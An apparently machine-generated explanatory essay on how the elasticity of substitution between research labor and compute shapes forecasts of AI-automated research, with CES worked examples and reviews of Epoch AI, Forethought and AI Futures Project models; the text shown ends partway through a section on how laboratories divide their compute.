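# Whether fixed inputs hold back AI progress when AI automates research: the elasticity of substitution between research labor, compute and physical capacity

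## The inputs to AI research and what the elasticity of substitution measures

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. In forecasts of AI progress, it affects how much additional researchers would speed up research when computing power is fixed. Suppose a laboratory had ten times as many equally good researchers but no more chips. If testing each idea takes a set amount of computing power, the new researchers would have to wait for chips and research would go no faster. If careful thought can replace most of the tests, research might go several times faster.

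AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to track how large that part is. Automated researchers are software, so their number can grow much faster than the number of chips, chip factories or power plants. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) ask how a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, would change the pace of AI progress. They report that experts disagree wildly, including about how far progress depends on computing power, which can't grow as quickly as the number of AIs.

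### What AI research runs on

Research labor is the mental work of proposing ideas, writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. AI can supply this input more directly than any other, but every AI researcher needs chips to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count AI researchers by multiplying the quality of the algorithms by the amount of inference compute (computing power for running trained models) and dividing by the compute that one AI researcher needs. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can therefore get ten times as many AI researchers either by making its models run on a tenth of the compute or by taking chips away from other uses.

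OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, as quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The starting share is unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI labor still takes a small share of research budgets compared with human staff and experiments.

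Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas. To test a new training method, for example, a researcher has to train a model with it, often a small one, and compare the result with the old method. Training compute is used for the final training of a model. Inference compute runs the finished model, for paying customers or for research. "Compute" can mean any of these, and arguments about bottlenecks go wrong when they switch between meanings. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, Tadepalli (2026) builds a model of automated research that includes only inference compute, and warns that this model cannot describe a shortage of training or experiment compute.

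Final training runs account for a small share of research and development compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released, so the remaining 90% at OpenAI is an upper limit on the share spent on experiments.

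Serving customers takes less than half of Anthropic's compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill reached $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

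Data is another input, and AI systems can generate some of it themselves, as spending on synthetic data shows. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of high-quality data as a possible bottleneck, but they also cite earlier work which found that most algorithmic progress gets more out of the same amount of data. If that is right, data is unlikely to be the bottleneck.

Compute depends on chip factories and electricity. AI can help design a chip or plan a power plant, but somebody still has to build it, so the thought experiment holds chips constant. Real laboratories do get more of them. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's spending triples each year. These figures measure spending rather than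 the number of chips, but compute is clearly growing. Treating it as fixed is a simplification for a period when research labor grows so much faster that the growth of compute hardly matters.

### From prices to a formula

de La Grandville and Solow (2016), in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, trace the elasticity of substitution to John Hicks's *Theory of Wages* of 1932. Economists write it σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent.

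If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that wants to produce the same amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher. If compute per researcher rises by about 20%, σ is about 2. If it rises by only about 5%, because extra experiments are of little use without people to design and interpret them, σ is about 0.5. The definition uses prices because a firm's response to them shows how easily it can substitute one input for the other. Each value of σ applies to one pair of inputs, and writers on AI use σ for several different pairs.

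A forecaster who wants to know about ten or a thousand times the labor needs a formula that covers every mix of inputs. The usual choice is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced in 1961; *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) tells the history. It reads:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

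Here F is research effort, K is the compute available for research (the laboratory's experiment compute, in the opening example) and L is research labor. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The exponent ρ determines how easily one can replace the other, and σ = 1/(1−ρ).

The link between ρ and σ comes from how a laboratory minimizes its costs. It adjusts its mix of labor and compute until the last dollar spent on either input buys the same amount of extra research. If w is the price of labor and r is the price of compute, this condition is w/r = [(1−γ)/γ] × (K/L)^(1−ρ). When w/r rises by one percent, K/L must rise by 1/(1−ρ) percent for the condition to hold again, and that percentage is σ by definition.

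If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements. Research needs both, and a shortage of one limits what any amount of the other can do. At the extreme of σ = 0, they combine only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so ten times as many researchers would add nothing without more of the other input.

At σ = 1, the exponent ρ is 0 and the formula above is undefined, but as ρ approaches 0 the function approaches K^γ × L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas function. In this case, each doubling of labor raises output by the same percentage.

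If σ is above 1, ρ lies between 0 and 1 and the inputs are substitutes. The formula then implies that research is possible without compute, since F stays positive when K is zero. Nobody believes this of machine learning, so a σ above 1 can at best describe some range of input mixes, even though the CES function assumes the same σ for all of them.

### The ceiling

Choose units so that the laboratory starts with K = 1 and L = 1. Then F = 1 whatever γ and ρ are, and every later value of F is a multiple of the starting effort. Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, because a large number with a negative exponent is a small number. The labor term disappears, and what remains is

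F = γ^(1/ρ)

This ceiling is the most that unlimited research labor could achieve with the original chips. It exists only when σ is below 1. When σ is 1 or higher, F grows without bound as research labor increases.

With γ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the formula reduces to F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). This is like a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on computing. Ten times the labor cuts the thinking from 0.5 to 0.05 of the project's original duration and leaves the computing at 0.5. The project then takes 0.55 of its original time, so research runs about 1.8 times as fast. With infinite labor, the thinking would take no time and the computing would still take 0.5, so research would run twice as fast. The other rows of the table use the same general formula with other values of ρ, keeping γ = 0.5 and compute unchanged.

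| σ | ρ | Labor ×2 | Labor ×10 | Labor ×100 | Labor ×1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

The elasticity of substitution, σ, makes little difference at first as research labor grows. Doubling labor speeds up research by a third if the inputs are strong complements and by just under a half if they are easy substitutes. With ten times the labor, σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 still give similar speedups. With a thousand times the labor, the speedup is three times as large at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.83. The gap keeps widening after that, because the speedup levels off toward 32 times at σ = 0.83 but grows without limit at σ = 1.

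This makes σ hard to learn from experience. To gather evidence easily, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with both doubled. The answers would be useful, but a manager would need to distinguish a speed-up of 33% from one of 41% to tell a world with a ceiling of 2 from a world with no ceiling, and probably no one can. A question about a hundredfold increase would separate the cases better, but no manager has seen such an increase. Statistical estimates have a similar weakness. The research organization Forethought points out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that studies of σ in the wider economy often use data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold.

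The ceiling also becomes extremely sensitive to σ as σ nears 1. Forethought computes ceilings for a range of exponents, again with γ = 0.5. When the exponents are converted to σ, the ceilings are 4 at σ = 0.67, 32 at 0.83, about 100 at 0.87 and about 1,000 at 0.91. Most empirical work would not be able to distinguish 0.87 from 0.91.

γ gets less attention but also matters a good deal. In the units used here, it equals compute's initial share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill guess that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75 at AI laboratories, and they use 0.67. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.67 lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.83 from 32 to about 7. The ceiling would be about 14 with γ at 0.59 and about 4 with γ at 0.75. If their guess is roughly right, the ceilings for γ = 0.5 are too high.

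The table also assumes that research speed rises in proportion to research effort. Whitfill and Wu allow for a smaller rise by raising F to a power λ of at most 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.5, a ceiling of 32 would fall to less than 6. The table also covers only a single step and leaves out the difficulty of finding further ideas, which helps determine whether research keeps accelerating.

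### Why an output elasticity is something else

An output elasticity, which is easily confused with σ, is the percentage by which output rises when one input grows by one percent and the others stay the same. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.67 for compute is an output elasticity, meaning that one percent more compute with the same staff yields about 0.67% more research effort. They take the figure from compute's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues prove that each input's cost share equals its output elasticity if the firm minimizes its costs and doubling every input would double its output. If the firm misjudges its needs, the share still reflects what it believes about them.

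A figure of 0.67 gives no information about σ, so although it is below 1, it does not show that compute and labor are complements. In the table above, the output elasticity of labor starts at 0.5 in every row, whether σ is 0.5 or 2, which is why a doubling gives such similar results. The rows diverge as labor increases further because the output elasticity changes, and σ determines the direction and speed of that change. After a tenfold increase in labor, the output elasticity has fallen to 0.09 for σ = 0.5 and to 0.39 for σ = 0.83, is still 0.5 for σ = 1, and has risen to 0.76 for σ = 2.

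### Where the money goes when thinking becomes cheap

Since output elasticities equal cost shares, those same figures describe the laboratory's budget. Suppose AI lowers the price of research labor until a cost-minimizing laboratory chooses ten times as much of it per unit of compute. At σ = 0.5, the price of labor relative to compute must fall a hundredfold for this to happen. The laboratory's spending on labor then falls to a tenth of its spending on compute, and compute's share of the budget rises from 50% to 91%. Compute's share rises to 61% at σ = 0.83, stays at 50% at σ = 1, and falls to 24% at σ = 2. De La Grandville and Solow state the general rule that, with two inputs, the faster-growing one gains income share if σ is above 1 and loses it if σ is below 1.

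When inputs are complements, spending shifts toward whichever input has not become cheap. William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) gives the classic account of this for whole economies. It divides the economy into two sectors, one where output per hour of work grows at a steady rate, as in manufacturing, and one where it stays constant. Baumol's example of the second is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes five players half an hour each however advanced the rest of the economy becomes. Both sectors have to pay the same wages, and wages rise with productivity in manufacturing, so the cost of a manufactured good stays level while the cost of a concert rises without limit. Economists also call this the cost disease (University of Bristol, *The Baumol model of unbalanced growth*).

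If buyers keep spending the same shares of their money on goods and concerts, the output of concerts shrinks toward zero relative to the output of goods. If they instead keep buying concerts and goods in the original ratio, workers have to move into music. Baumol shows that the share of labor in the stagnant sector then approaches 100%, and that the economy's growth rate falls toward zero if the workforce is constant, even though the factories improve as fast as ever. He does not use σ, but his first case corresponds to σ = 1 between the two products and his second to σ = 0.

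In AI research, the roles have been the reverse of those in the opening example. The price of compute fell steeply relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, according to Whitfill and Wu's data, so human thought corresponded to the horn quintet and compute to the manufactured good. Automated research labor would switch these roles, because thinking would get cheaper every year while experiments on scarce chips would not.

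The mechanism can also work between tasks within research labor. Tadepalli models research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. As AI models become more efficient, automated work becomes abundant, and the pace of research comes to depend on the human tasks, unless AI learns to do those too.

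## How the elasticity enters a forecast of AI progress

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to extend a past trend. If algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability) has tripled every year, a forecaster may expect it to triple again next year. But laboratories achieved past growth with rapidly growing research inputs. Tadepalli uses growth rates that come to about 2.5-fold a year for algorithmic efficiency and 2.4-fold a year for staff at the leading laboratories. Anyone who extends the efficiency trend assumes that the inputs will keep growing as they did.

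Once AI does the research, labor can grow faster than compute. The past trend in AI progress then becomes a poor guide, because it comes from a period when the two grew together. A forecaster needs a formula for how progress depends on each input, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one of its parameters.

### The law of motion

Economists call such a formula a law of motion. Whitfill and Wu write it as

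Ȧ = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is its increase per unit of time. F(K, L) is the CES function for research effort, and λ is the exponent that allows for duplicated work. The constant θ only sets the units. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the slope of a trend line on a logarithmic chart:

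Ȧ/A = θA^(φ−1) F(K, L)^λ

If φ is below 1, each gain in efficiency makes the next proportional gain harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. With constant effort, the growth rate stays constant if φ is 1, and progress speeds up if φ is above 1.

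Suppose φ = 0.5, λ = 0.5, and efficiency is currently growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. If research effort stopped growing today, efficiency would rise 2.4-fold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. For efficiency to keep tripling every year, research effort would have to triple every year too.

### Three conditions for explosive growth

When AI systems can do everything that human researchers do, research labor becomes

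L = H + AK_inf/c

where H is human labor, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs when A = 1. Algorithmic efficiency now appears on both sides of the law of motion. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the algorithms further.

Whitfill and Wu ask when this loop makes the growth rate of A rise without limit if human labor and both kinds of compute are held fixed. As A becomes large, the human term H becomes negligible and labor grows in proportion to A. Growth from then on depends on σ.

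If σ is below 1, fixed experiment compute caps research effort. Near the cap, F is practically constant, so the growth rate changes only through the factor A^(φ−1) and keeps rising only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

If σ = 1, F is the Cobb-Douglas function K^γ × L^(1−γ). With K fixed and L proportional to A, effort is proportional to A^(1−γ). Raising that to the power λ and multiplying by A^(φ−1) gives a growth rate proportional to A^(φ + (1−γ)λ − 1). The growth rate rises with A if φ + (1−γ)λ is above 1.

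If σ is above 1, the labor term eventually becomes much larger than the compute term, and F grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1), so growth accelerates only if φ + λ is above 1. The weight γ doesn't affect this condition because labor alone can keep raising F.

### Returns to research

Forecasters usually combine λ and φ into one number, the returns to research:

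r = λ/(1 − φ)

When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the example with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, r is 1.

In *Takeoff speeds report*, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2023, Tom Davidson explains why r = 1 is a natural threshold. If 1,000 AI researchers need a year to double the cumulative effort put into AI software, the next doubling takes twice as much work. If r is above 1, efficiency more than doubles during that first year, so the same chips can run more than 2,000 researchers, who finish the next doubling in less than a year. If r is below 1, the chips run fewer than 2,000 researchers, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

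The argument counts only researchers, so it fits the case where labor can replace experiments. For φ below 1, the three conditions can be restated in terms of r:

| σ | Condition for explosive growth | The same condition in terms of r |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | no value of r is high enough |
| 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | r > 2 if γ = 0.5; r > 3 if γ = 0.67 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |

Tadepalli gives a central estimate of 1.07 for r and also collects published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Taken at face value, most of these values imply an explosion if σ is above 1, but none do if σ = 1. The comparison is rough because the studies define and measure r in different ways, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on σ even when everyone agrees about r.

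Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. These figures could mislead because they have already been multiplied by 1−γ, which the paper sets at 0.5. The median corresponds to r = 2.4 as defined here, which just passes the test for σ = 1.

They reached 1.2 by adjusting a single measurement five times. In computer vision, training efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They doubled this to 2.8 because better training also yields more capable models, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be inventing algorithms for ever larger hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because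 returns should worsen as software improves. Each step is reasonable, but several rest on guesses. The result would have fallen below 1 if any one of the three reductions had been somewhat larger.

An earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used the test in a similar way. It argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, laboratories will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then speed up greatly whatever the returns to research, r, but r determines whether it keeps accelerating after that.

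### What the long-run conditions leave out

The conditions describe what happens as A grows without limit, so they can be misleading about the first few years. At σ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the ceiling on research effort is about 10^30 times the starting level. The table puts this case in the row where an explosion is practically impossible, but no laboratory would come near the ceiling. Any forecast that matters would therefore be practically the same at σ = 0.99 as at σ = 1.01.

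Even a low ceiling allows a large temporary acceleration. Suppose σ = 0.83 and γ = 0.5, so that the ceiling is 32, and let λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, so that r = 2. If AI labor becomes abundant enough to raise effort to the ceiling immediately, efficiency at first grows 32 times as fast as before. The growth rate then declines as ideas get harder to find. It returns to its old level when efficiency has risen by a factor equal to the ceiling raised to the power r, or 1,024. That gain takes less than two years, compared with more than six at the old pace of tripling every year. With a ceiling of 2 and r = 1, by contrast, efficiency would only double before growth fell back to its old rate.

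Even when the conditions for acceleration hold, the acceleration can be slight. At Forethought's median settings, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. In the paper's model, returns also fall to zero as software approaches the limits of what any algorithm could do, so the acceleration eventually ends.

Another assumption in Whitfill and Wu's law is that better algorithms raise effective research labor but not effective experiment compute. If the same algorithms cut the compute that each experiment needs, effective experiment compute grows along with labor. Doubling both inputs doubles F at any σ, so the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 even if σ is below 1, and a low σ is an obstacle only if the scarce input stays scarce.

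Even if σ is high, progress could be slowed by research steps that have to happen in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that the standard law of motion lets research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. Trammell's counterexample is trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they have to identify, build and test the improvements in sequence, usually more than once. Parts of AI research are also sequential, since later steps of a training run depend on earlier ones.

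Trammell adds an input called parallelization technology, which lets researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, this technology or the research inputs themselves, so σ = 0 between the two. If the technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than algorithms improve, an explosion takes longer. If it improves more slowly than algorithms do, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody has good estimates of which case applies. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how much faster they solve it.

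### The values that forecasting models assume

Davidson's 2023 report came with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The model's median forecast was that AI would be able to do all cognitive work by 2045, and would get there 3.6 years after it could do 20% of it. Tadepalli lists the model among those that set σ between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. With σ around those values, bottlenecks in the wider economy are severe, and GDP in Davidson's model would rise only about fourfold if cognitive labor grew without limit while physical capital and technology stayed the same.

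Software research faces a weaker limit in the simulation. By the time AI can do all cognitive work, software nearly always doubles in less than six months, but Davidson notes that the simulation omits bottlenecks from computational experiments. The model therefore can't show whether a shortage of experiment compute would hold research back. Davidson also reran the scenarios with the feedback from automation switched off. In the central scenario, AI then took 14 years instead of 5 to go from 20% to 100% of economic tasks.

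Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. Investment buys compute, compute makes AI more capable, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Compute therefore grows within the model, unlike in the case where chips are fixed. Its σ describes substitution between tasks in the economy and, according to Tadepalli, is 0.61, with an upper value of 0.83. If the same values applied to research labor and experiment compute, with γ = 0.5, the ceiling would be 3 at the central value and 32 at the upper one.

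*GATE* gives users limited control over how labor tasks, capital and fixed inputs substitute for one another. Epoch AI also warns that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's own predictions. It considers the model most useful for studying qualitative patterns, so neither value of σ is strong evidence about AI laboratories.

Tadepalli nevertheless borrows 0.61 as a central value and runs the most explicit sensitivity test on σ, varying it from 0 to 0.83 while also varying five other parameters. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulated cases. Learning the true value of σ would remove 2% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration becomes self-sustaining, while learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%.

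The σ in this test differs from Whitfill and Wu's, so the result doesn't show that theirs hardly matters. Tadepalli's σ measures how well automated research tasks can replace those that people still do, not how well labor can replace experiments. A low σ holds back progress only if AI is slow to take over the remaining tasks, and in most of the simulated cases it takes them over fast enough. The usual obstacle is slow growth in efficiency, which σ doesn't affect. The test also uses only values of σ below 1, so it never crosses the value at which Whitfill and Wu's conditions change.

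The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE*, which both divided research into many tasks that AI gradually learns to do. It treats coding labor and experiment compute as separate inputs and combines them in a CES function with a median ρ of −0.155, or σ of about 0.87. The group is very unsure of the most that unlimited coding labor could speed up research, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

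Progress can accelerate indefinitely in this model even though σ is below 1, because the output of the CES function is multiplied by what the modelers call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The ceiling on the CES function doesn't limit taste. Growth speeds up on fixed compute if taste improves enough with each gain in efficiency to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This had a 38% chance of happening under the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modelers. The time from an automated coder to superintelligence depends heavily on how fast taste improves. The ceiling and how much research slows when there is less experiment compute also matter.

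In 2026 the project changed how it forecasts the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version by one of the forecasters starts from a speed-up of 2, doubles the part above 1 every five months, and assumes the automated coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20, which takes about 21 months. The update also added the time needed to train new models with improved algorithms, which made very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. σ doesn't capture this training delay, which is also a bottleneck.

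Davidson and Houlden set σ = 1 in the Forethought paper and hold compute fixed. They imagine an AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labor. They assume this speeds up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

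These probabilities depend almost entirely on the initial speed-up. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so with compute fixed, fitting three years of overall progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Under the paper's assumed distribution, the initial speed-up has a 60% chance of exceeding 6 and a 17% chance of exceeding 20, the speed-up needed to fit ten years into one. The full simulation gives 57% and 18%, so later acceleration in some runs and slowdown in others barely change the totals.

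σ therefore matters mainly because it affects the size of the first jump. Davidson and Houlden count the gain in thinking speed in full but allow for duplicated work among the 30 copies, so 900 times the labor counts as about 230 times. With σ = 1 and a compute weight γ of 0.5, their formula gives a speed-up of 15. The same calculation gives 8.7 at the AI Futures Project's σ of 0.87, 7.5 at 0.83, 2.8 at 0.61 and 2 at 0.5. σ has to be at least about 0.8 to fit three years of progress into one. Raising γ to 0.67 also cuts the speed-up at σ = 1 from 15 to 6.

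Besides using the formula, Davidson and Houlden cite five researchers whose answers imply software speed-ups of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was put. The assumed range of 2 to 32 also covers values of σ from 0.5 to about 1.25. A reader who thinks σ is 0.61 can therefore still use the paper by looking at the low end of its range, where a year brings about a year and a half of progress.

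### A forecast for one year

A worked example shows how σ changes a forecast. Algorithmic efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, and research labor jumps tenfold on the first day and stays at that level. Experiment compute either remains fixed or grows smoothly to 3.3 times its starting level by the end of the year. The 3.3-fold growth is between the rates Epoch AI reports for compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic.

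The example sets γ, λ and φ to 0.5, so r is 1. The tenfold increase in labor includes any labor that better algorithms add during the year. The table below shows the factors by which algorithmic efficiency rises in the first year under these assumptions. The last column uses a thousandfold increase in labor instead.

| σ | Labor ×10, compute fixed | Labor ×10, compute growing | Labor ×1,000, compute fixed |
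|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 17 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 99 |

At σ = 0.5 with compute fixed, ten times the labor is just enough to keep the old trend going. Without the extra labor, efficiency would have risen only 2.4-fold. Letting compute grow helps about as much as raising σ from 0.5 to 1, so the number of chips the laboratory will get matters about as much to the forecast as σ does. With a thousand times the labor, σ matters more than everything else in the example.

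The results also depend on λ and φ separately. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, r is still 1, but ten times the labor on fixed compute now gives 3.0, 4.5 and 5.8 for the three values of σ. The result for σ = 0.5 hardly changes, while the others rise because duplication wastes less of the additional effort.

Fast growth in the first year doesn't show that the acceleration will last. If labor stays at ten times its old level and compute stays fixed, efficiency in the original example grows only 2.0-fold, 2.2-fold and 2.4-fold in the second year for the three values of σ. Even the growth at σ = 2 is below the old trend, because ideas have become harder to find and neither input has grown since the jump. Efficiency keeps growing faster than before only if research labor keeps rising, and the lower σ is, the sooner further increases stop helping.

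## The view that scarce compute will hold research back

Many people who build AI systems expect a shortage of compute to limit research, no matter how many automated researchers there are. They argue that machine learning is an experimental science. Theory rarely predicts whether a new training method will help, so researchers have to test it, which requires compute.

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that researchers have long lists of ideas to test. They try an idea at several scales, try to understand what went wrong and decide what to test next. Small tests can mislead them, because a change that helps small models may hurt large ones. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 interview that Versolexis transcribed that a new idea won't hold up in the main system unless a laboratory tests it at a reasonable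 scale. Henry Josephson, whose team at the University of Chicago studied past algorithms, says the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find.

People who hold this view accept that better researchers can get more out of each experiment. But in Forethought's summary of their case, which it goes on to dispute, this gain runs out once the experiments are well chosen, and after that more researchers add little. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and a fixed stock of chips can't supply them. In the law of motion with φ = 0.5, if research effort is stuck at its ceiling, the growth rate halves every time efficiency quadruples.

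Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (2025) takes the argument furthest, claiming that a laboratory should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of the best humans, because the chips could run experiments instead. That goes too far. Suppose 1% more experiment compute raises research effort by 0.9%, and 1% more labor raises it by only 0.1%. Moving 1% of experiment compute to AI researchers would still raise research effort if it increased research labor by about 10% or more.

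A post on Interconnects makes the weaker claim that laboratories are unlikely to give AI systems full control over billions of dollars of scarce compute for research. A reader replied that AI systems that made fast research progress would save far more compute than they used. OpenAI has increased the share of its research compute that goes to coding inference a hundredfold, which suggests that at least one laboratory considers this use of compute worthwhile.

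### Epoch AI's argument from the rest of the economy

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) gives the best-known economic version of the argument. Epoch AI grants that if researchers were the only input, software progress on fixed chips would be about as likely as not to keep accelerating on its own. But research also needs data from experiments, and Epoch AI thinks researchers and experimental data are probably complements.

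Epoch AI's first piece of evidence is that, among the areas of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI accepts that this pattern can't show how strong the complementarity is. The number of research staff was also growing quickly, so the pattern doesn't separate the effects of compute and labor either.

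Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy, where complementarity is common. For example, it cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval that put σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. At that value, according to Epoch AI, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Further progress would require more chips. AI could speed up chip production too, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably well beyond it.

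The article doesn't show how it arrived at this figure, but the CES function can be used to check it. If σ is 0.7, ρ is −0.43, and with γ = 0.5 the ceiling on the speed-up is 0.5^(1/−0.43), or about 5. Forethought gets 6 because it rounds ρ to −0.4. With γ = 0.67 the ceiling is only 2.5. At either value of γ, research on fixed chips could never run ten times as fast as now.

Epoch AI's figure describes how far efficiency can rise before the acceleration ends, which is different from a limit on speed. Suppose AI labor starts at the level of the old human workforce and then grows in proportion to efficiency. A one percent gain in efficiency lowers the growth rate of efficiency by (1−φ) percent because ideas get harder to find, but the added AI labor raises it by λ percent times the output elasticity of labor. Growth therefore accelerates only while that elasticity is above (1−φ)/λ, which equals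 1/r.

At σ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, the output elasticity of labor falls from 0.5 to 0.27 as labor grows tenfold. Growth never accelerates if r is 2 or less, and if r is between 2 and 3.7, the acceleration ends within one order of magnitude. At r = 2.4, the equivalent of Forethought's median, growth peaks when efficiency has slightly more than doubled. Epoch AI's figure is therefore correct for most published values of r, if σ is 0.7.

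The total gain can be larger if automation makes labor abundant all at once. With a ceiling of 5, growth then stays above its old rate until efficiency has risen by a factor of about 5^r. That factor is less than 6 at r = 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, but almost 50 at r = 2.4.

The argument's weak step is applying an elasticity of 0.7 from manufacturing to AI research. Forethought replies that AI research offers more ways around a shortage than manufacturing does. Tadepalli reported in October 2026 that the values of 0.5 to 0.67 in growth models still come from studies of capital and labor, and that direct estimates for research compute and research labor range from no substitution to easy substitution.

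Epoch AI also points out that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion of progress. This suggests that the tasks within research are complements, although Epoch AI notes that it doesn't directly show that labor and experiments are complements. The observation dates from early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that signs of AI speeding up AI research had emerged over the previous year. Epoch AI calls its evidence low-quality and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more. It concludes only that forecasters should treat a software-driven explosion as unlikely by default.

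### How laboratories divide their compute

Laboratories spend heavily on experiments, as we would expect if experiments are as important as this view holds. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Documents that OpenAI shared with investors listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so it put 2024 spending at $2 billion for research and $5 billion for research and training together. It estimated that the final runs of OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million.

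These figures are rough. The investor documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion, which is still only about a quarter of the $5 billion.

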